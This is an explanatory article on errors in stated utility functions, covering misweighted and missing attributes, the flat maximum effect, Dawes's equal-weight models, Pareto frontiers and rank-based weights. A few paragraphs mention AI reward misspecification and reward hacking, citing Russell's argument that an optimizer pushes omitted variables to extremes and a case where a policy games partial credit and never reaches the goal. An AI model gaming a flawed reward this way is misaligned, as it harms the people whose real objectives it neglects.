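# Errors in a stated utility function: flat maxima among few options and extreme optima in large search spaces

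## What can be wrong with a stated utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a decision maker might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It is decision theory's standard description of what an agent wants, whether the agent is a person, a firm or a computer program. The agent scores each available option and takes the one with the highest score. When an option could turn out in several ways, its score is its expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

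EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is the option and s is a state of the world that the agent does not control. Smith and von Winterfeldt's *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2004) traces the modern form of the rule to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1947 how to derive a utility function from a person's preferences among gambles. Decision analysis, which Ronald Howard named in 1966, turned the rule into a practical method for helping people decide.

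The theory takes the utility function as given, but in practice somebody has to write it down, and the written version may not match what the person concerned really values. The true utility is the function that ranks outcomes as the person really values them. The proxy utility is the function that somebody states, or that a machine learns, and that the agent optimizes instead. An agent can follow the rule perfectly and still choose badly if the proxy differs from the true utility.

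### Adding up attributes

Most options differ in several respects at once. An attribute is one measurable respect in which they differ and about which the decision maker cares. The simplest way to combine attributes, and the most common, is to give each one a weight and add:

V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each xᵢ is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 for the worst level on the scale to 1 for the best. Each weight wᵢ determines how much that attribute counts relative to the others, and the weights sum to 1.

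A tenant is choosing a flat by rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), commute (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 m). These ranges come from an experiment in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), but the flats and the weights are invented. For now, we assume that these weights, with straight-line scores, give the tenant's true utility.

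| | Rent (weight 0.6) | Commute (weight 0.3) | Shops (weight 0.1) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | €690, score 0.9 | 13 km, score 0.2 | 300 m, score 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Flat B | €960, score 0.6 | 6 km, score 0.9 | 340 m, score 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Flat C | €1,230, score 0.3 | 5 km, score 1.0 | 100 m, score 1.0 | 0.58 |

Flat B scores highest, by a small margin. The full €900 range of rent changes V by 0.6, so a difference of 0.01 in V is worth €15 a month to this tenant. This conversion makes the errors below easier to judge.

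The three flats are the tenant's feasible set, meaning all the options available. The range of an attribute is the difference between its worst and best levels in that set, so the range of rent here is €540, which is narrower than the €900 scale. An attribute's weight depends on the scale used to measure it. If the tenant rescaled every attribute to run from the worst to the best of these three flats, the weights would have to change to 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09 to represent the same preferences.

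Some comparisons need no weights. A fourth flat, D, costs €1,050 and is 8 km from work and 340 m from the shops. Flat B is cheaper, closer to work and equally near the shops, so B dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. No positive weights can put D ahead of B. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier, where switching to another option to improve one attribute always worsens another. A, B and C all lie on it. Errors in the weights can therefore lead the tenant to choose the wrong flat on the frontier, but not a flat off it, as long as the weights stay positive.

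However, an undominated option may not come first in the additive formula under any weights, as Morton (2017) notes in *Multiattribute value elicitation*. For example, nothing dominates a flat E at €870, 11 km and 340 m, but either A or B scores higher whatever the weights. A tenant who can pay at most €870 and cycle at most 11 km might still prefer E to all the others.

### Three errors

The most obvious error is in the weights. If the tenant had written 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, flat A would have ranked first, with 0.72 against 0.64 for B. The tenant's real preferences would be unchanged, so living in A would give a true utility of 0.65, compared with 0.67 for B. The loss is the true utility of the best option minus the true utility of the option that the proxy ranks first, which here is 0.02, or €30 a month. If the weight on shops stays at 0.1, flat B ranks first for any rent weight between about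 0.38 and 0.62, so the tenant can understate the rent weight by a lot without changing the choice, but overstating it slightly costs €30 a month. Equal weights on all three attributes lead to flat C and a loss of 0.09, or €135 a month, which is the largest loss that any positive weights can produce with these flats.

A missing attribute is one that true utility depends on and the proxy leaves out. If the tenant forgets the commute and keeps the other two weights, flat A wins easily, even though it has the longest commute of the three. The loss is again only 0.02, partly because A is cheap and partly because nothing on the list is farther out than 13 km. Forgetting an attribute changes the scores in the same way as giving it a weight of zero, but the omission is harder to find. The usual check is sensitivity analysis, which Danielson (2023), in *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis*,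 describes as changing a model's inputs to see how the results respond. An analyst can vary every weight in the formula without testing the missing attribute.

In Morton's example of a choice among five houses, House 5 matches House 2 on price, location and size but lacks "character", so House 2 dominates it. If the buyer leaves character off the list, the two houses tie, and the buyer could choose House 5 by tossing a coin.

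The formula can also have the wrong form, even if it includes every attribute and every weight is correct. The scores in the table assume that each kilometre off the commute is worth the same. Suppose instead that the tenant's real value has diminishing returns, so that the first kilometres saved matter most, and that it follows the square root of the score. Flat A's commute then counts for 0.45 instead of 0.2, and A becomes the best flat, at 0.72 against 0.68 for B. The straight-line formula still puts B first, so a tenant who follows it loses about 0.04, or €60 a month. Morton draws a similar curve for house prices, in which a saving of £40,000 is worth 50 points to a buyer facing a price of £220,000 and about 30 points at £160,000.

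Curvature is the mild version of this error. Adding up also assumes that the value of a change in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others, and sometimes it plainly does. A house buyer who wants somewhere to exercise may care about a nearby park or a nearby swimming pool, Morton points out, but much less about the second once the first is there. In health economics the sum breaks down altogether: extra life of zero length has no value however good the health, so analysts multiply length by quality instead of adding them. Wendt (1973), in *Some Criticisms of the General Models Used in Decision Making Experiments*, was already questioning whether the additive model was correct, and cited a more general form due to Ralph Keeney:

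1 + W·V = (1 + W·w₁x₁)(1 + W·w₂x₂)…(1 + W·wₙxₙ)

The constant W governs how strongly the attributes interact. As W shrinks toward zero, the formula turns into the plain weighted sum.

AI researchers sort errors in a similar way. The function they write down is usually a reward, the score an AI system is trained to increase. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) constructed nine flawed rewards across four test environments and sorted them into three classes. Misweighting means the same as it does for the flats. In an error of scope, the reward covers only part of the relevant area. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. This is close to a missing attribute. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different measure to capture the same concept. Decision analysts call such a measure a proxy attribute, such as an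 emergency service's response time used in place of lives saved.

A stated utility function can differ from the true one without being wrong. For example, doubling every number in the tenant's formula doesn't change which flat to rent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly defines a misspecified reward as one that doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective.

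### How analysts obtain the weights

Nobody can observe a person's weights directly. The quick method is to ask how important each attribute is. People answer readily, but Morton considers the questions meaningless. The question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer until someone specifies how much money and how many lives.

Swing weighting fixes this by asking about specific changes. Morton asks the buyer to imagine a house that matches the worst of the options on each criterion, then choose which criterion to raise to its best level first, and which next. The buyer then states how much each later improvement is worth as a fraction of the first. In the five-house example, this gives weights of 1.00 for cost, 0.85 for closeness to the centre, 0.50 for size and 0.30 for character.

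In the trade-off procedure, the analyst derives the weights from comparisons between flats instead of asking the tenant for fractions. The analyst describes two flats that both cost €1,500 and are both 500 m from the shops, the worst values on those scales. The first has the best commute, 5 km, and the second has the worst. The tenant lowers the second flat's rent until the two seem equally good. If the tenant stops at €1,050, half of the rent scale is worth the whole commute scale, so the commute gets half the weight of rent. If a similar comparison for the shops ends at €1,350, the shops get a sixth of the weight of rent. Since the weights must sum to 1, they are 0.6 for rent, 0.3 for the commute and 0.1 for the shops.

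Even with this careful method, the weights depend on how the analyst sets it up. Sun and colleagues had 336 people weight three attributes of a flat twice, once by trading the others against their most important attribute and once against their least important. Consistent answers would give the same weights both times. The average weights, from the most to the least important attribute, were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135 with the first procedure and 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116 with the second. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring, the habit of adjusting too little from a starting point, which here is the worst level of the attribute being adjusted. Most participants put rent first, so it is fair to try both sets of weights on the flats in the table. A and B are practically tied with the first set, but B leads by 0.05 with the second. Some individuals' weights shifted far more than the average,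 by up to 0.66 on the middle attribute.

Other distortions have a known direction:

- Weights should grow with the range of an attribute. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports that direct importance ratings did not respond to the range at all, and *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjust in the right direction but too little.
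- Splitting an attribute inflates it. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe an experiment in which "job security" received more weight once the researchers had divided it into the stability of the firm and the security of the particular job.
- People overweight proxy attributes. In another experiment that they describe, subjects gave pollution levels more weight than their own concern about pollution-related illness could justify.

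*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* compared four methods of eliciting a person's weights by having 200 subjects weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites. No independent measurement of those weights exists to show which method is right, so the paper judged the methods partly by how well they agreed with one another.

Attributes go missing earlier, when people list what they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students, who had recently chosen a business school, to write down every objective relevant to that choice. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them. The 62 who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 on average, 7.6 of which they had not written down. Checklists encourage people to tick items, so the raw count probably overstates the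 problem. The rankings are stronger evidence, because 71% of the students had overlooked at least one objective they later placed in their own top five, and 10% had overlooked the one they placed first. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) attributes the omissions to people considering too few kinds of objective and thinking too shallowly about each kind.

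### Two claims about what the errors cost

When there are only a handful of options, quite different weights tend to lead to the same choice or to one nearly as good, so errors in the weights often do little harm. Decision analysts call this the flat maximum. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats it as an advantage, since a user can pick whichever model is cheapest to build and easiest to understand.

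Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing an objective that omits some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about any of them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a reward function leads to severe misalignment by giving even slight credit for a state that is useful only as a step toward the goal. The policy with the highest average score stays in that state and never goes on to the goal.

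Both claims are about choosing whatever scores highest on a function that is somewhat wrong. It is not obvious why a small error in a machine's reward should end in disaster when a tenant can misjudge the weights and lose only €30 a month. But the two literatures rarely study the same situation. Decision analysts typically vary the weights on attributes that are all in the formula, and they choose from a short list that someone else drew up. Russell removes an attribute and lets the optimizer move the variables as far as they will go. So the disagreement may come from the kind of error, the set of options, or both. The stepping-stone case suggests that the kind of error cannot be the whole explanation, since the function there gives a little credit in the wrong place but leaves nothing out.

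## Why do wrong weights often cost so little?

An early general account of the flat maximum came from psychology laboratories. In the mid-1950s, researchers began paying subjects in perception experiments for correct answers, reasoning that money would lead them to report what they saw or heard as accurately as they could. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) calculated that a careless subject would lose very little under such schemes, so the payments gave subjects little reason to be careful. They didn't claim the discovery, which they thought others had already made "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

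In one of their examples, a subject looks at two objects and says which is brighter, for one cent if right and nothing if wrong. After looking, the subject has some probability in mind that the first object is the brighter one. The best rule is to answer "first" whenever that probability is above 0.5. Suppose the subject uses some other cutoff c. If every probability from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, the average earnings per trial, in cents, are

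EV(c) = 0.75 − (c − 0.5)²

A cutoff of 0.4 costs a subject a hundredth of a cent per trial, or 1.3% of the best possible earnings. A cutoff of 0.25 costs about 8%. A subject who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses only about 11%.

The loss grows with the square of the error because a smaller error changes fewer answers and also reduces the average loss from each changed answer. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 changes the answer only when the probability lies between those values, which happens on a tenth of the trials. On those trials the two answers are nearly equally good, and the wrong one costs a tenth of a cent on average, so the average loss over all trials is a hundredth of a cent. Doubling the error changes twice as many answers and doubles the average loss from each, which quadruples the total loss.

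These percentages slightly understate the effect of a poor cutoff, because someone who ignores the objects and tosses a coin still earns half a cent per trial. Paying attention to the objects can add at most a quarter of a cent, and a cutoff of 0.25 loses a quarter of that. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also point out that 1% of the money at stake in a very large decision is still a lot. They still found the result depressing, because it meant that the exact probabilities and payoffs decision theorists work hard to obtain hardly matter.

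The tenant's weights behave like the cutoff. Flat A overtakes flat B when the rent weight is 0.02 above the true one and the weight on shops is unchanged, and the loss from choosing A is also exactly 0.02. An error in the weights changes the choice only if it crosses such a threshold, and when the threshold is close to the true weight, the wrong flat is nearly as good as the right one. Over many lists of flats, with thresholds scattered fairly evenly, the average loss again grows with the square of the error.

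### An upper limit on the loss

An average says nothing about how bad a single case can be. For additive utility functions, a few lines of algebra give a limit. Let w be the true weights and w′ the proxy's weights. Let a be the option that is really best and b the option that the proxy ranks first. The loss is

Loss = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Since the proxy scores b at least as high as a, the same sum with the proxy's weights, Σ w′ᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the loss can't make the total smaller, so

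Loss ≤ Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ)

No two options differ on attribute i by more than its range Rᵢ. Therefore

Loss ≤ Σ |wᵢ − w′ᵢ| Rᵢ

Each wrong weight can make the chooser lose at most as much utility as the size of its error times the range of its attribute. The number of options does not appear in this formula.

The tenant gave weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The absolute errors add up to 0.2, and each attribute is scored from 0 to 1, so the loss can't exceed 0.2, or €300 a month. This limit holds for any number of flats, provided they all lie within the original scales for rent, commute and shops. The three flats in the example span narrower ranges, which lowers the limit to 0.14, or €210, and the actual loss was €30.

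The limit also applies to the elicitation errors that Sun and colleagues measured, using two procedures whose average weights differed by 0.117 in total. If one set were a tenant's true weights and the tenant used the other, the mistake would cost less than €200 a month on any list of flats within the scales.

The loss can reach the maximum given by the formula. Suppose the true weights on two attributes are 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy weights them equally. There are only two options, and each scores 1 on a different attribute and 0 on the other. The proxy rates them the same, so it can't rule out the worse option, which has a true utility of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Choosing it loses 0.2, the maximum. The square law therefore usually holds, but the worst-case loss grows in direct proportion to the error.

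The guarantee depends heavily on the attributes' ranges, since doubling an attribute's range doubles the maximum loss from a given error in its weight. The formula also covers a forgotten attribute, which has a proxy weight of zero. The tenant who leaves out the commute can lose at most 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or €360 a month, when choosing among the three flats. That limit exists only because no flat on the list is more than 13 km from work.

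### How closely two sets of weights agree

Most losses fall well short of the limit, partly because different weights tend to score options in much the same way. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Suppose the attributes are standardized, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the options, and suppose they are uncorrelated with one another. When one multiplies out the two weighted sums, all the terms that mix different attributes average to zero, which leaves

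r = Σ wᵢw′ᵢ / (√Σ wᵢ² · √Σ w′ᵢ²)

The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, drawn as arrows. With true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an equal-weight proxy, the angle is about 20 degrees and the correlation is 0.94. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have a correlation of 0.98 with the tenant's mistaken weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.85 with equal weights.

The cosine of a small angle falls short of 1 by only about half the square of the angle (in radians), so small errors in the weights do little harm, for a similar reason as before. If all the true weights are positive, they also can't point very far away from equal weights. The worst case is a person who cares about only one attribute, and even then the correlation with equal weights is 0.71 for two attributes and 0.58 for three.

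Getting the direction of an attribute's weight wrong is far more serious than getting its size wrong. If the proxy has weights of the right size (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) but the wrong sign on the most important attribute, the correlation drops to −0.32. If the wrong sign is on the least important attribute instead, the correlation is 0.79.

Agreement improves further if the attributes are positively correlated, as school grades and test scores usually are. Whichever of them gets more weight, the same candidates tend to come out on top. The statistician Wilks showed in 1938 that with enough positively correlated variables, almost any positive weights give nearly the same scores. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, gives an approximate formula for the agreement between a set of weights and equal weights:

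r² ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

Here v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and α measures how far the attributes move together. α rises toward 1 as positively correlated attributes are added. With uncorrelated attributes, α is 0 and the formula reduces to the cosine. Weights spread evenly between zero and some maximum have a v² of one third, which gives a correlation of 0.87 for uncorrelated attributes. With ten attributes whose average correlation is 0.4, it rises to about 0.98. Negative correlations between attributes lower it. Rozeboom warns that the formula gives only what to expect from a typical set of weights, and that an unlucky set can do noticeably worse.

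The best-known claim of this kind is a theorem in Wainer (1976), *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*. Wainer considered regression, the standard method of finding the weights that best predict a known outcome. If the best weight on a standardized predictor is β and someone uses a instead, the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains falls by (β − a)². For example, a predictor whose best weight is 0.9 explains 81% of the variance at that weight, and any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most one percentage point. The theorem covers k uncorrelated predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to Wainer, replacing all these weights with 0.5 reduces the share of variance explained by less than k/96 on average.

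That figure is half the correct value. The average squared error over an interval of that width is 1/48, but the printed proof gives 1/96 because its integral omits the probability density. Rozeboom notes that Laughlin published a correction in 1978, and identifies a deeper problem with the theorem, whose assumptions allow at most three predictors. Uncorrelated predictors can't explain more than 100% of the variance, so their squared weights can't sum to more than 1. Weights spread around an average of 0.5 have squares that average more than 0.25, so the squares of four such weights would sum to more than 1.

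With three predictors, the best weights explain roughly 81% of the variance, and the corrected loss is about 6 percentage points. This is still fairly small, but it doesn't justify Wainer's conclusion that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights. Rozeboom considered the theorem almost irrelevant to practical prediction. The case for equal weights as a general policy has to rest on how they perform with real data.

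### Equal weights against experts and regression

Much of that evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who with Corrigan published a comparison of weighting methods in 1974. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum "improper" if its weights are not chosen to best fit the data. The weights might come from intuition or a random number generator, or they might all be equal.

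Dawes tried to predict the ratings that faculty gave in 1969 to 111 graduate students admitted to the University of Oregon's psychology department between 1964 and 1967. The five-point scale ran from outstanding to dropped out in academic difficulty. He used three facts from their applications: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard admissions test), undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. Predictions using regression weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings when tested on students not used to fit the weights. Predictions using equal weights had a correlation of 0.48. The correlation for the admissions committee's own judgments was only 0.19, but that figure covers just 23 of the students because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year.

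Dawes presents this study with four other comparisons. Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each comparison, fixing only the direction of each attribute in advance. The figures are correlations with the true outcome, and those for judges and random weights are averages.

| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
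|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades of the same 90 students, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

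Weights that were random except for their sign did at least as well as the average judge every time. Dawes also fitted a weighted sum to each judge's own predictions. These models did better than the judges they imitated, apparently because a formula, unlike a person, applies its weights consistently. But they did no better overall than random weights, so the judges' sense of how much each attribute mattered seems to have added little to their knowledge of whether it counted for or against.

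Equal weights beat regression in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three used the same 90 students and ten predictors. Nine students per predictor is too few to estimate good weights. Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 per predictor before it beats equal weights on new cases. In the psychiatric study, which had almost 80 patients per predictor, regression explained 21% of the variance and equal weights explained only 12%. So equal weights do well partly because the fitted weights they are compared with are often wrong too.

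The ellipses show that a wrong formula can be as harmless as wrong weights. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three attributes leaves out these interactions, yet it had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Like the true value, the sum always rises when any attribute increases.

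Dawes's approach requires someone to choose attributes that matter and know which direction is better for each. A higher level of each attribute must also point toward a better outcome whatever the levels of the others. Dawes and Corrigan's advice was "to know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In Dawes's view, experts are good at choosing the attributes and their directions but bad at combining the information. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did.

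Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, repeated the claim fourteen years later with much the same conditions. The sizes of the weights often matter little if their signs are right, and they matter least when the attributes are positively related. The exception they mention is a "suppressor" variable, which rises with the outcome on its own but should get a negative weight once the other variables are in the formula. They did not find such variables typical of the problems they reviewed.

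The flat maximum means that better weights would not have helped much, but the predictions are still not good. A correlation of 0.48 leaves 77% of the variance in the faculty ratings unexplained, and even the best weights chosen in hindsight leave 71%.

A flat maximum can help someone who has to build a scoring system, because a simple formula will do. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* argues against treating flatness as a "curse of insensitivity", using credit scoring and the prediction of sudden infant death as examples.

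### From predicting to choosing

A high correlation means that two formulas agree across the whole list of options, but a tenant rents only one flat, so only the top option matters. Dawes did not think this distinction mattered much, since most social decisions come down to ranking candidates, and a correlation reflects ranks well. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, had already argued that it matters a great deal. Dominated options, which nobody would choose, can make two formulas appear to agree because both rank them low. McClelland therefore measured the chosen option's utility as a share of the best attainable utility.

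When options are scattered evenly in all directions, the two measures are equal. If the true and proxy scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.94, the option with the highest proxy score has, on average, 94% of the best option's advantage over an ordinary one.

The shape of the Pareto frontier can keep the loss from wrong weights small. Suppose a person can have any combination of two good things, x and y, with x² + y² ≤ 1 and neither below zero. The options fill a quarter of a circle, and the curved edge is the frontier. The person values the two equally, so true utility is 0.5x + 0.5y, and the best option is x = y ≈ 0.71. The table shows the results of optimizing a proxy with other weights, along with the limit from the formula above.

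| Proxy weights | Option chosen (x, y) | True utility | Loss | Loss as a share of the best | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.707 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.83, 0.55 | 0.693 | 0.014 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.92, 0.39 | 0.657 | 0.051 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 29% | 1.0 |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 almost quadruples the loss. Ignoring y completely leads to a loss of 29%, even though y is half of what the person cares about.

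At the best point on the curve, a small step to the right gains almost exactly as much x as it loses y. The person values x and y equally, so the step loses almost no value. Further along, the curve gets steeper, and each additional bit of x means giving up more y than the last. A slightly wrong proxy moves the choice a short distance along the curve, roughly in proportion to the error in the weights. The loss from each extra step also grows in proportion to the distance already covered, so the total loss grows with the square of the error.

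The calculation is short. The proxy picks the point on the circle that lies in the direction of its own weights, and the true utility of that point, as a share of the maximum, is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the proxy's:

share kept = cos θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2

This is the same cosine that gave the correlation between two sets of scores. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the angle is about 11 degrees, or 0.2 radians, and half its square is 0.02.

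McClelland used the same quarter-circle with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Choosing with equal weights keeps about 90% of the attainable utility. Reversing the weights, so that the less important attribute counts three times as much as the other, loses 40%. Flatness limits the loss from moderate errors in the weights, but not from an error as large as a reversal.

This curve contains infinitely many options, so a flat maximum doesn't require a short list. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards's general argument applies fully when the possible actions form a continuum. The flat maximum comes from the frontier's rounded shape. On a nearly straight frontier, a small error in the weights can move the choice from one end to the other.

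Dawes's main example of a real choice is the Denver police department's selection of a bullet. In 1974, the police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed ammunition with a hollow-point bullet, which they said was better at stopping a person from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them. The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three attributes: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The experts then rated the bullets on each attribute without having to say which bullet they favoured.

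The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

The case is good evidence for choosing the attributes carefully, but weaker evidence that weights don't matter. The new bullet dominated the old one, so the weights affected only which of the undominated bullets would replace it. Dawes mentions in a footnote that there were only eight undominated bullets.

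McClelland reanalysed the choice using two attributes, stopping effectiveness and avoiding severe injury. The experts had rated 80 bullets, but only three could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Equal weights select the middle one of these, which scores 0.28 for stopping effectiveness and 0.86 for avoiding injury. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness is 0.6 or less, this bullet delivers at least 85% of the attainable utility. It delivers 65% if the weight is 0.7, and 28% if only stopping effectiveness matters.

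## When do wrong weights cost a lot, though no attribute is missing?

Equal weights predicted the ratings of Dawes's graduate students well partly because grades and test scores tend to rise together. McClelland points out that they don't rise together among the candidates who are hard to choose between. An admissions committee can prefer a student with a test score of 700 and a grade average of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5 without using weights, but it needs weights to choose between a student with high scores and low grades and one with the reverse.

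The hard choices are between options on the Pareto frontier. With two attributes, the frontier option that is best on one is always worst on the other, even if the attributes are positively correlated across the full list. In the Denver bullet data, stopping effectiveness and avoiding injury had a correlation of −0.98. In the standard procedure that Klimack (2002) describes in *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions*, analysts remove dominated options before they ask for weights, which leaves the kind of list on which weights matter most.

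### What negative correlations do to the scores

Suppose three attributes are standardized and every pair of them has the same correlation, ρ. If someone uses equal weights in place of the true weights w, the correlation r between the two sets of scores follows from

r² = (1 + 2ρ) / (3[(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ])

If the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares sum to 0.38. With the same error in the weights each time, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98 when ρ is +0.4, 0.94 when it is zero, and 0.71 when it is −0.4.

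The agreement falls because an option that is high on one attribute now tends to be low on the others, so most of the differences cancel in an equal-weight total. At ρ = −0.4, these totals have a fifth of the variance they would have if the attributes were uncorrelated. At −0.5, the lowest possible value for three attributes, every option gets the same total, so equal weights can't rank them.

Stillwell and Edwards (1979) report in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* that David Seaver, then a graduate student, noticed the problem in 1973. He scored 1,000 options on five attributes, with true weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1, and compared these scores with the scores from other weights. He then repeated the comparison using only the 100 options that no other option dominated. The table gives the correlations between the true scores and the others.

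| Weights used | All 1,000 options | The 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| Right order, but too even (9, 7, 5, 3, 1) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Equal | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reverse order (1, 3, 5, 7, 9) | 0.34 | −0.16 |

In 1976, Newman, Seaver and Edwards used a computer to simulate choices with two attributes. Stillwell and Edwards report that equal weights ordered the options poorly in most of the simulated cases where the attributes had a substantial negative correlation.

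These correlations can be a poor guide to how much utility a wrong choice loses. On the quarter-circle frontier, with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12% of the variance in the true scores, yet the option they select delivers 90% of the attainable utility. The two formulas score most of the curve differently, but their highest-scoring points are fairly close together.

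Wrong weights can cause a large loss even on a short list. Stillwell and Edwards made up eight cars with random scores on four attributes, and four of the cars were undominated. With true weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best car scores 78.7. Equal weights select another car, whose true score is 65.1, a loss of 17%. Yet across the four undominated cars, the scores under equal weights and the true scores have a correlation of 0.90.

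The Automobile Club of Southern California rated 24 cars on 11 attributes and gave the most weight to fuel economy. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, rescored the cars with other weights. The weights mattered because economical cars tended to be slower, noisier and less crashworthy. The Volvo 164E came first under the club's weights, with 68 points. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, but it scored 59 under the club's weights.

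McClelland counts this as a 13% loss, which understates it. The worst car on the list had 44 points, so choosing the BMW gives up 9 of the 24 points between the best car and the worst.

Changing the weights mattered less in a comparison of seven plans for desegregating the schools of Los Angeles. Edwards had scored the plans on 144 measures, and no plan dominated another. When Stillwell and Edwards replaced the school board members' weights with equal ones, several plans changed rank, but the same plan stayed first. Wrong weights can lead to a much worse choice once dominated options are removed, but they don't always.

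### Knowing only the order

Seaver's results also suggest an easy remedy. Weights that were in the right order but much too even did almost as well on the undominated options as on the full list. Several researchers therefore proposed asking people only to rank the attributes, then using a formula to turn the ranks into weights.

The formula that has done best in simulations averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For n attributes, the one in position i gets

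wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

With three attributes, the rank order centroid weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, the centre of the region of weights that fit the ranking. A tenant who said only that rent matters most, then the commute, then the shops would get weights close to the true 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the centroid weights, flats A and B tie exactly, so the tenant could lose at most €30 a month.

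Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three such formulas and found all of them "surprisingly efficacious" at identifying the best option, with the centroid formula the most accurate. Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, cite later simulations in which centroid weights led to the same choice as the true weights in 79% to 88% of cases.

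That still leaves a different option in first place in up to a fifth of cases, so it matters how much utility is lost in those cases. Suppose the options lie on the quarter-circle frontier, the person knows which of two attributes matters more, and every true weight from 0.5 to 1 on that attribute is equally likely. The centroid weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and choosing by them loses 2.6% of the attainable utility on average and 11% at worst. Choosing by equal weights loses 12% on average and 29% at worst.

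Ranking the attributes also works well in two of the real cases. It leads to the same Volvo as the automobile club's weights. For the Denver bullets, McClelland calculates that weights of 0.67 and 0.33 in the right order always deliver at least 88% of the attainable utility. The wrong order is much worse. If the true weight on stopping effectiveness is 0.4 and someone uses 0.6, the chosen bullet delivers only 64%.

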